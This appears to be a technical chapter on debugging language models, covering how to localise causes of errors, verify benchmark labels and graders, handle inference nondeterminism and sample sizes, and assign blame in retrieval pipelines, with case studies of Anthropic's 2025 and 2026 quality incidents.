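# Debugging language models: finding the causes of errors and why they are hard to localise

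## What counts as a bug in a language model, and where its cause can lie

Debugging a language model means finding out why it gives a wrong or unwanted output, and showing that the supposed cause is the real one. The term comes from software engineering, as do many of the methods, such as reproducing the error, narrowing down its source, changing something and rerunning the tests. These methods carry over fairly well to systems that learn from data, but the assumption that every error sits at some line of code applies much less well.

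### Written behaviour and learned behaviour

In ordinary software, people write the program's instructions, so a wrong result can be traced to an instruction that someone can change, though finding it may take a long time. In August and September 2025, faults in the serving software degraded the answers of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one fault in which an operation that picks out the most probable next words sometimes returned completely wrong results. This happened only in certain configurations, and the behaviour changed depending on whether debugging tools were running. The engineers still managed to reproduce the fault with a short piece of code that failed on one kind of chip but ran correctly on an ordinary processor, and they replaced the operation.

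A trained model contains no hand-written instructions for its behaviour. Stanford DAWN's *Debugging Training Data for Software 2.0* (2018) contrasts Software 1.0, where a person's code defines what the program does, with Software 2.0, where a neural network's weights define it and the data determine the weights. The code that runs a language model multiplies and adds numbers, and it can do this without error while the model gives a wrong answer.

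There is also usually no specification to check the behaviour against. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, built a training system with a machine-checked proof that it computes its updates correctly. They could do this because correctness can be defined mathematically in that case. Nobody can write a corresponding theorem for whether a message is a complaint. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that people need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour in software logic without data. The standard of correctness therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as human labels or a reference answer, which can also be wrong.

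A *text classifier* assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels. A *language model* gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. A program builds an answer by repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the text and running the model again. Modern neural networks of either kind first turn each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and then pass it through a stack of *layers*. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using *weights* set during training. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its *activations*.

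Training begins with a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, a reward signal scores them, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more likely.

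Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort customer messages into complaints and non-complaints, and it classifies 1,800 of 2,000 test messages correctly.

### Failure, bug and cause

A *failure* is an output that is wrong or unwanted by a stated standard. A *bug* is a fault in the data, the training, the weights or the surrounding software that makes failures more likely. The classifier's 200 wrong answers are failures. If a batch of mislabelled training messages caused thirty of them, that batch would be a bug. Something is a *cause* of a failure if changing it alone would have prevented the failure.

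*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys work in which people correct models after seeing explanations of them. The survey found at least three meanings of "bug" in use.

Selsam and colleagues define a bug as an implementation error, as in ordinary software. They describe a programmer who derives a formula by hand, gets the sign of one term wrong and puts the result into a larger program. The program runs, but its plots are disappointing. Noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical instability could produce the same plots, so the programmer looks everywhere else first. Implementation errors can therefore go undetected indefinitely.

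Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu (2016), in *Debugging Machine Learning Models*, use "bug" to mean "a particularly damaging or inexplicable test error". In the terms above, that is a failure, since it refers to the wrong answer without specifying its source. They then search for a "fix", a small change to the training labels after which a retrained model does better on the failed cases. They assume that the cause lies in the training data, so their method will propose labels to change even when the cause is elsewhere.

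Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) use the term most broadly. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, they define a bug as any contamination of training or prediction that leads the model to give wrong answers or to "learn error-causing associations". Under the second part of this definition, a bug can exist before anyone sees a failure. In one experiment, they placed every bird in the training pictures against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The resulting image classifier would seem to work as long as birds kept appearing against skies, but it could also tell sky from bamboo with 97 percent accuracy in pictures with no animal.

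Adebayo and colleagues also count defects in the test input as bugs, including inputs unlike anything in training. It seems better to separate two cases. If the software prepares inputs differently at test time than it did in training, the software is at fault. But when a customer writes in an unfamiliar dialect, the message triggers the failure without being defective, and the bug, if there is one, is that the training data lacked that dialect.

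"Debugging" also has two meanings. Some researchers use it to mean finding the cause of an error, while others, including Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, also require a repair. A repair can work without revealing the cause. In *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging*, Shbita, Gentile and colleagues (2026) tested models on turning descriptions into diagrams written in a markup language. Worked examples in the prompt raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, from 64.63 to 80.58. The examples are a good remedy, but they don't establish that the prompt was the bug, since they may have made up for something the model never learned.

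### Where a cause can lie

The first possible cause of an error is the test itself. Shbita and colleagues report that several models failed the same items on question-answering benchmarks, which made them suspect the benchmarks. They re-examined the reference answers, dropped unreliable metrics and made the automatic judge agree more closely with human experts. Correctness scores for four models rose by 0.14 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the models themselves had not changed.

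The cause of a bug can also lie in the software around the model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 705 failures that users of three families of open models had reported on GitHub. Most were crashes, but in 239 cases the program ran and produced bad output, such as garbled text, endless repetition or answers that broke off. Incompatible software libraries accounted for 67 of these cases and wrong configuration settings for 63. Another 41 came from the code that splits text into tokens and handles the special markers that structure a conversation.

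The study drew on reports to the models' code repositories and excluded failures during the developers' own pre-training. Its list of root causes has no category for something a model learned wrongly from its data. The figures therefore show how common each software cause is relative to the others, but they don't measure how often training is to blame, so they don't show that bad output usually has a software cause. They are still a good reason to look at the token-handling code before theorising about the network.

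The prompt can be at fault even when nothing is wrong with the software or the weights. Many products put a *system prompt*, a standing set of instructions, before the user's input. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to its coding tool's system prompt to limit the length of the model's messages. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop, so they took out the length limit. Two earlier changes had already made the tool worse in March and early April. One lowered the default for how long the model reasons, and the other introduced a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning. Anthropic had undone both before it added the length limit. The three changes affected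 different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline.

A bug's cause can also lie in the training data. Shbita and colleagues found that a Granite model from IBM did badly at filling in missing code. The code it wrote was largely correct but wrongly indented. They traced the fault to something like a line of code in the step that prepared the training examples. That step cut programs at logical boundaries, so the missing middle piece rarely contained any indentation to learn from. After they cut the programs at random points instead and trained on the result, the share of single-line gaps filled correctly at the first attempt rose from 0.15 to 0.72. The comparison is not quite clean, because the retrained model started from the base version of Granite, while the first tests used the instruction-tuned one. But the pattern of errors fits the explanation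 closely, and the different starting point alone is unlikely to explain so large a gain.

In reinforcement learning, the reward can teach a model the wrong thing even when every example is sound. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) links to a reward signal for such words in the "Nerdy" personality setting. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this setting produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other settings.

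Finally, the weights themselves can be faulty, as when a coding error resets some of them to their untrained values, a case that Adebayo and colleagues tested. More often, they carry a fault that began in the data or the reward. Saying that the problem is in the weights is then true but nearly useless, because it is true of everything a model has learned. The distinction still matters in practice, because correcting the source of a fault doesn't fix weights already trained with it. OpenAI removed the goblin reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit anyway.

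### Four things "where is the error?" can mean

*Localisation* means narrowing a failure's cause to something more specific than "the model". People who ask for it may want any of four things. Suppose the complaints classifier files the message "Thanks for nothing, the parcel came broken" under "other".

One can look for the cause of an error in the input, the training examples or the components of the network. In the input, it might be the word "Thanks", without which the classifier would have answered "complaint". In the training examples, it might be several hundred polite notes that begin with "Thanks", all correctly labelled "other". In the network, it might be the components that carried the effect, where a component is anything from a single unit to a whole layer.

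Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, give these three questions a common form. For an input x and a model output f(x), an attribution method assigns a score φᵢ(x) to each input feature i, a score ψⱼ(x) to each training example j, or a score γₖ(x) to each component k. They argue that the methods all work in much the same way, either by removing or altering something and observing the output, or by using gradients to estimate the effect of doing so. Their table of methods is good evidence for this. If they are right, the methods should also share weaknesses. For example, removing one word at a time misses effects that depend on two words together, and removing one training example at a time likewise misses effects that depend on two examples together.

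Answering questions about components requires reading activations, and two tools for this will come up often. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations to see what information they contain, such as whether the message mentions a parcel. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second model that rewrites activations using a few active "latents" out of many, and people can often interpret these latents individually.

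The fourth question is which step in an output went wrong first. This hardly arises for a classifier that emits one label, but it is pressing for a language model that writes a long solution, or for an *agent*, a model that acts in steps by running programs or calling other tools. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this step exactly. Z is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. Step i is a *decisive error* if correcting the action at that step would have changed Z from 1 to 0. If several steps qualify, the target is the earliest one. The visible symptom may appear much later. In systems with several parts, errors can also grow or disappear as they pass from one part to the next, as Nushi, Kamar and colleagues observe in *A Human-in-the-loop Approach for Troubleshooting Machine Learning Systems* (2016).

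"Thanks", the polite notes and some set of units could all be correct answers for the same failure, because they answer different questions. An answer to one question cannot replace an answer to another. For example, the company could know that "Thanks" tipped the decision and still not know which training messages to add.

### Changing anything changes everything

The definition of a cause above requires changing one thing and leaving everything else alone, which is often impossible in a learned system. Sculley and colleagues call this difficulty *entanglement* and sum it up in the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

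Suppose a simple model scores messages as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures talk of refunds and x₂ counts exclamation marks. Both features and the target are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8 because people who want refunds tend to use more exclamation marks. Training by least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error, gives w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.25.

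Suppose we now delete the refund feature and retrain the model. Exclamation marks partly predict refund talk, so training adds part of the refund feature's weight to theirs, giving w₂ + 0.8 × w₁ = 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65. Their weight has more than doubled, even though we didn't change the exclamation-mark feature itself. If w₂ had started at −0.1, it would have ended at 0.3, with the opposite sign.

With both features, the model accounts for about 51 percent of the variance in the target. Deleting the refund feature and leaving the other weight unchanged lowers this to 26 percent, while retraining without the feature lowers it only to 42 percent. Both drops are valid measures of the feature's importance. The drop after deletion shows how much this particular model relies on the feature, and the drop after retraining shows how much any model of this kind would lose without it. Someone debugging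 a model needs to know which of the two a method measures.

Sculley and colleagues extend the principle beyond input features to learning settings, data selection and "essentially every other possible tweak". The principle also applies to repairs. If a model has trained on a badly calibrated input signal, its weights have adjusted to the bad calibration, so an unannounced correction to the signal can make the model worse.

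Ordinary software has this problem too. Anthropic reports that the fault in Claude's word-picking operation became visible only after engineers removed an older workaround that had been hiding it. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that faults also mask one another in traditional programs, but argue that in learned systems the problem arises from the nature of the method and affects all behaviour. That seems right, although the example above needed retraining before anything changed. Large networks can show a similar effect with their weights frozen, because they spread information over many units and later layers can partly compensate for a part that someone has switched off.

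## Checking that the error is real and that the model is at fault

Four checks are worth making before looking for the cause of an error in the training data or the network: whether the reference answer is right, whether the grader applied it correctly, whether the failure recurs when the same input runs again, and whether it persists when the weights stay fixed and the software around them changes. They are best done in this order because each check usually takes less work than the next, and a later one means little if an earlier one fails.

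### Wrong reference answers

Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that an average of at least 3.3 percent of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic language model, cites this figure alongside a later estimate of 6.49 percent for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam.

Even such low rates can account for many of a model's apparent failures. Suppose 3.3 percent of the labels on the 2,000 customer messages, or 66, are wrong. If the complaints classifier is as accurate on those messages as on the rest, it answers about 59 of them correctly, and the test counts all 59 as errors. Nearly 30 percent of its 200 recorded failures would then be correct answers. This share rises as a model improves, because it makes fewer real mistakes while the wrong labels remain.

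So the failed items are the ones to check first. For *Jais 3*, the developers audited every item that at least one of their strongest baseline models got wrong. They removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, with removal rates ranging from 0.6 to 18.2 percent across benchmarks. This procedure misses an item if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, which could easily happen with a popular misconception.

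With answers from many models, one can also look for bad items statistically. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, assume that a single ability θ drives success on a benchmark. A model's chance of answering item j correctly is then σ(θ − zⱼ), where zⱼ is the item's difficulty and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Models that do well on the other items should therefore also do better on item j. If they do worse, the item is probably flawed. Experts inspected the 50 most suspicious items on each of nine benchmarks, and on the worst benchmark 84 percent of those items had real flaws.

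An item can also break the pattern because it tests a separate skill, so someone still has to read it. The method needs answers from a varied set of models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. A company with one classifier and a private test set therefore can't use it.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a similar indicator, computed from 114 models. Of the items the indicator flagged, 81 percent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the rest. Some of the errors came unchanged from older datasets, so two benchmarks may agree only because they contain the same error.

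Expert authors make these errors too. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, but in June 2026 its maintainers corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts at 42 percent of the total. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes reference answers in a clinical benchmark that were wrong because the model used to prepare them had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. Another item asked for a correction that didn't apply to the patient described. The right response was to decline, which the benchmark would have marked as a failure.

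### Faulty graders

A grader is a program or second model that compares a model's output with the reference answer. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The grader that Truong and colleagues examined accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Of the first 100 GSM8K questions they reviewed, about 30 had some fault, and 93 percent of those faults were grading problems. Checking the question and reference answer won't reveal a grading problem like this, because both are correct, so someone has to read the model's output.

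A language model used as the grader handles "$7.00" but makes errors of its own. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 4,181 olympiad-style problems and graded the answers twice, once with the benchmark's original judge, Omni-Judge, and once with GPT-5 mini. Switching to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. Excluding cases where the dataset was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 percent, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different. The sample contained only disagreements, so it leaves out errors that both judges made.

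In one of the dataset errors, the problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs but omits (9, 2), which also works because 85 divided by 17 is 5. GPT-5 gave a complete answer. GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to treat the reference as correct, marked that answer wrong, while the weaker judge accepted it.

For code, the grader is usually a set of tests. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem report from an open-source Python project, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 59.4 percent of the tasks had serious faults in the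 tests or the description.

In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name crashed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't specify. One task described a single fault in a root-finding function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

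The 59.4 percent applies to tasks chosen because a model struggled with them. The audit found about 82 broken tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, but the true share could be higher because it didn't cover 362 tasks. The 59.4 percent is more relevant to debugging, since a developer who tried to explain a repeated failure on this benchmark had a better than even chance of studying a broken task.

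A passing result can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced it. The material was evidently in its training data. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass.

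The harm done by defective test items depends on what one wants to know. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost unchanged. Defective items often affect all models similarly, so comparisons between models can still be valid. But rankings can also change, and Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after a revision of the benchmark. An explanation of a particular failure can be wrong if that item is defective, even when the ranking is unaffected.

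### Failures that come and go

If the answer key and the grader are sound, the next step is to run the same input again. The software around a language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly this choice favours likely tokens, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable one. The same prompt should then always give the same output, but in practice it often doesn't.

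This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. If they kept three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010. Real systems keep more digits, but they add very long lists of numbers in each layer.

For the ordinary running of a language model, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) rejects the common explanation that the order of addition changes between runs because many processors work in parallel and the first to finish has its result added first. On a graphics chip, multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times gives results identical to the last bit.

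The main cause is variation in batch size. A server processes several users' requests together, and its addition routines divide the work differently for small and large batches to keep all the processors busy. This changes the order in which numbers are added. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one person's answer can change with the number of other people using the service, though not with what those people write.

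Most of these differences are too small to matter. But when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny change can swap their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model.

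*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change the output. The effect is worst in models that reason at length before answering, because an early difference can grow over more text. A classifier that outputs one label is much more stable, and its label is likely to change only for messages close to its decision boundary.

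An agent's environment adds another kind of variation to its results. Anthropic describes a task on which some models begin by installing large software libraries. If the memory limit is tight, the machine runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models do the mathematics with the standard tools and succeed. The failure is real, but the model's approach and the server's memory limit cause it together. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since recalibrated its limits on time, processors and memory to reduce such failures.

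It's therefore better to record how often a failure occurs than only that it occurred. One failed run followed by a successful one establishes very little. If an output appears in 0.8 percent of runs, like "New York City" above, it takes 373 independent runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

### How many questions a comparison needs

The same problem affects whole test scores. Suppose a new version of a model scores 78 percent where the old one scored 80. To tell a real fall from luck, one normally fixes two error rates in advance. A test at the 5 percent level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. A test with 80 percent power detects a real fall of the stated size four times in five. If each version answers its own random set of questions, the number needed per version is approximately

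n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the chosen error rates. Here that is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1716) / 0.0004, or about 6,500 questions for each version. Many benchmarks are far smaller. With one run on each of 89 tasks, the standard error of an 80 percent score is about 4 points, twice the difference in question. The problem gets worse when one looks only at a small group of inputs.

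Giving both versions the same questions greatly reduces the number needed. Most of the luck in a score comes from how easy the questions happen to be, and this luck cancels when both versions answer the same ones. The difference between the scores then depends only on the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If d is the share of such questions, the formula becomes n = 7.85 × (d − 0.02²) / 0.02². If the new version breaks 4 percent of the answers and repairs 2 percent, d is 0.06 and about 1,200 questions are enough. If the two versions' successes were unrelated, d would be 0.33 and the formula would again give about 6,500.

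Running each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the random variation between runs. It doesn't reduce the variation that comes from which questions are on the test, so asking 100 questions 65 times each is no substitute for asking 6,500 different questions.

### September 2025: three faults at once

The remaining check is to keep the weights fixed and change the software around them. The fault in Claude's word-picking operation, described in the previous section, was one of three that overlapped in August and September 2025, and Anthropic's account shows how confusing such an overlap can be.

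On August 5, the system that distributes requests began sending about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. These servers had been set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once, and they gave worse answers to ordinary requests. The routing was also "sticky", so after one request had gone to a wrong server, the same user's follow-ups were likely to go there too.

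On August 25, engineers deployed a faulty configuration to the servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Answers to English questions could have Thai characters in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault had been hidden by a workaround that engineers added in December 2024, after they noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They eventually traced the dropped tokens to a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed. On August 26, 2025, the engineers deployed code that removed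 the mismatch, and they took out the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. Removing it exposed users to the third fault, a deeper compiler fault in a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens.

Then, on August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more ordinary requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted in the company's coding tool. Others noticed nothing, so users' reports contradicted one another.

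Anthropic says its own tests missed all this partly because they were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Even without these problems, the error would have been hard to detect while it affected few requests. Suppose misrouting cut the chance of success from 80 to 40 percent (these figures are invented, because the company published none). With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, the overall success rate would fall by 0.008 × 40 = 0.32 percentage points, and by the formula above, detecting that would take about 247,000 questions per version. With 16 percent misrouted, the rate would fall by 6.4 points, and about 680 questions per version would be enough.

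Engineers can find such a fault with far fewer requests if they sort them by the type of server that handled them. The comparison is then between 80 percent and 40, and a couple of dozen requests from each group should show the difference. But this only works if somebody has recorded which server handled each request and thinks to look there. Sticky routing also complicates the advice to rerun a prompt, because an affected user could repeat it ten times and keep reaching the same bad server, while an engineer elsewhere saw it work every time.

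The engineers rolled back the faulty configuration on September 2 and deployed the routing fix on September 4. They also rolled back the new word-picking code model by model, starting with Haiku 3.5, where they had first seen the fault. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there anyway. That was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show whether Sonnet 4 was ever affected.

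### April 2026: three changes to a product

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 followed a similar pattern, although Anthropic could quickly confirm that the servers running the model were fine. The problem was in the product built around the model.

On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because on high some users waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium gave slightly worse results but was much faster. Users found the tool less intelligent, and the company restored the old default on April 7. The software had worked as its developers intended and failed only by the users' standard.

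The March 26 change introduced a real bug. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. After a session had been idle for an hour, the software was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, so that resuming would take less computation. Instead, it deleted older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

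Users also complained that their usage limits were running out faster. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because the shortened conversations no longer matched the copies the system had stored to save computation. A worse model would not obviously have used up the limits faster, so this complaint was a useful clue that the cause lay in the software.

The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Employees had trouble reproducing it because it occurred only in stale sessions. An unrelated experiment on the company's internal servers made this harder, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and the company released the fix on April 10.

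The instruction to be brief came six days later and limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in a final answer. Engineers reverted it on April 20, after the line-by-line removal described in the previous section revealed a 3 percent drop. Removing one part of a system like this to measure its effect is called *ablation*.

A search like this can produce false alarms, because with enough lines and enough tests, some combination will show a drop by chance. This result is more convincing because the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Removing one line at a time can also miss joint effects, just as removing single words or training examples can. Anthropic writes that the instruction did its harm "in combination with other prompt changes".

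### Isolating the change responsible

Both investigations depended on knowing what had changed and when. A *change log* is a dated record of every change to the weights, prompts, settings, software and routing, which engineers can compare with the dates of the complaints. It has to include changes that look irrelevant. When complaints jumped on August 29, 2025, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because the change was routine.

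If sixteen changes separate a good version from a bad one, an engineer can find the faulty change in four tests by testing the version halfway between them and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. This assumes that only one change is at fault and that each test gives a reliable result. Neither assumption held in these incidents. With three faults active, complaints continue after an engineer undoes any one of them, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the change was harmless. Separating the complaints by symptom first helps, since Thai characters in an English answer and a general loss of quality probably have different causes.

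A *minimal reproducer* is the smallest input and piece of code that still produces the failure. Developers make one by deleting part of the input or code, running the case again, and keeping the deletion if the failure still occurs. When a failure is intermittent, each step needs enough runs to estimate the failure rate. Otherwise, a run that succeeds by chance makes the deleted part look necessary for the failure. The reproducer for the compiler fault left out the language model and kept only the search for the top tokens, so the compiler's developers could work on it directly.

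Engineers can also swap one component at a time, running the same weights and inputs on a different chip, with a different software library, or with an earlier version of the prompt. Ideally, putting the suspect component into a working system causes the error, and replacing it in the failing system removes the error. A single changed answer proves little, because a new chip or library also changes the rounding, so engineers compare failure rates over many inputs.

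Outsiders can do a version of this by using the same model through another provider. In the 2025 incident, two of the three faults never affected third-party platforms, and the third, misrouting, barely did. If a failure persists with the same weights after everything else has been swapped, as a trained-in habit like OpenAI's goblins probably would, the next place to look is the training or the network.

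### Why blame is hard to assign in a pipeline

Swapping works best when the components do separate jobs, but in many systems each component works on the output of the one before. Suppose the company with the complaints classifier also has an assistant that answers customers' questions. A retriever searches the company's documents, and a language model writes an answer from what the retriever finds, an arrangement called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A customer asks how long they have to return a parcel, and the assistant answers 14 days when the correct figure is 30.

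A natural first check is whether the retrieved documents contained the right answer. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a method for repairing systems that retrieve documents, attributes a failure to the reasoning or the answer's format if the evidence was sufficient, and to the retriever or the search query if it was not. One way to test this is to give the language model the correct document and run it again. If it now answers 30 days, better retrieval would have prevented the failure.

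But the retriever may have returned both last year's policy and this year's, and a better model would have used the dates to choose the right one. Repairing either component would then have prevented the failure, so each is a cause by the definition in the previous section. But if the model would answer wrongly even from the correct document, repairing the retriever alone would not prevent the failure, even though the retriever was faulty.

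In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) found a way to measure this in a system that captioned photographs in three stages. A visual detector listed words for what it recognised, a language model that never saw the picture turned the words into 500 candidate captions, and a reranker chose the best match. In one case, all three stages contributed to a caption that mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector proposed the word with a low score, the language model built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker picked that sentence.

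To find out which stage most needed work, the researchers paid people online to correct each stage's output. Other workers then judged the resulting captions for 1,000 pictures. The corrections simulate a nearly perfect component without anyone having to build it.

| Stage corrected by people | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
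| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but the reranker did. The table shows where a repair would help most, but this doesn't mean that most errors began in the reranker. It comes last, and a person choosing among its ten best captions can avoid mistakes from both earlier stages. For 19.2 percent of the pictures, most workers found no good caption among the ten, so reranking those ten better could not have helped.

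Some corrections made the captions worse. The detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After people removed the word, the language model wrote about a person instead, because a teddy bear in glasses was an unlikely phrase for the model. Correcting only the detector's words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 percent. So a component may be at fault even if correcting its output doesn't improve the result, because a later stage may be unable to use the better input.

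Retrieval systems that search several times add a further difficulty because each query depends on what the previous search returned. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested whether diagnostic methods can handle this dependence. They took runs that had ended in a correct answer, inserted a fault at a chosen search, and let the same model continue. When the run then failed, they knew where the fault was and could check whether each method located it.

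A simple rule, based on the idea behind *Doctor-RAG*, places the fault at the earliest search whose results contain too few words of the correct final answer. On questions that needed three searches, the rule was right in 91 percent of cases when the fault was in the first search, but never when it was in the second or third. It was nearly bound to be right about faults in the first search, because it picked that search in 96 percent of all failures. It picked the first search so often because intermediate results rarely contain the final answer, even in a good run.

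The researchers also changed single facts in otherwise relevant documents, which is harder to spot. When the fault was in the second search, a language model that read the record of the run correctly identified the faulty search in 49 percent of 51 failures. Repairing one search at a time while keeping the others unchanged identified it in 59 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Repairing one search and rerunning everything after it identified it in only 14 percent.

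That last result is surprising, because redoing the rest of the run seems the more realistic experiment. A likely reason is that the method tried the earliest search first. If the model redoes everything after the first search, it also repeats the second one, this time without the planted fault. The run then succeeds, so the method identifies the first search as the cause, although nothing was wrong with it. Anyone who debugs a long agent run by restarting it from an earlier point can make the same mistake. Pothuru and colleagues also gave all four of these methods the correct final answer, which someone investigating a live system often doesn't have.

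## Finding the groups of inputs on which a model fails

Once someone has confirmed that errors are real and come from the model, the next step is to find what they have in common. A *slice* is a set of inputs that share a describable property, such as messages that mention a refund, and an *error slice* is one on which the model does markedly worse. Suppose the company has now checked the labels on its 2,000 test messages and found that all 200 of the complaints classifier's errors are real.

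### Reading a random sample

The simplest way to look for error slices is to read the errors. Someone draws 50 of the 200 at random and writes a short note on each. They sort the notes into categories and define each category in a sentence. Then they go through the sample again and assign each error to a category, which researchers call *coding*. A second person codes the same errors using only the definitions. If the two often disagree, the definitions are too vague to use for counting errors.

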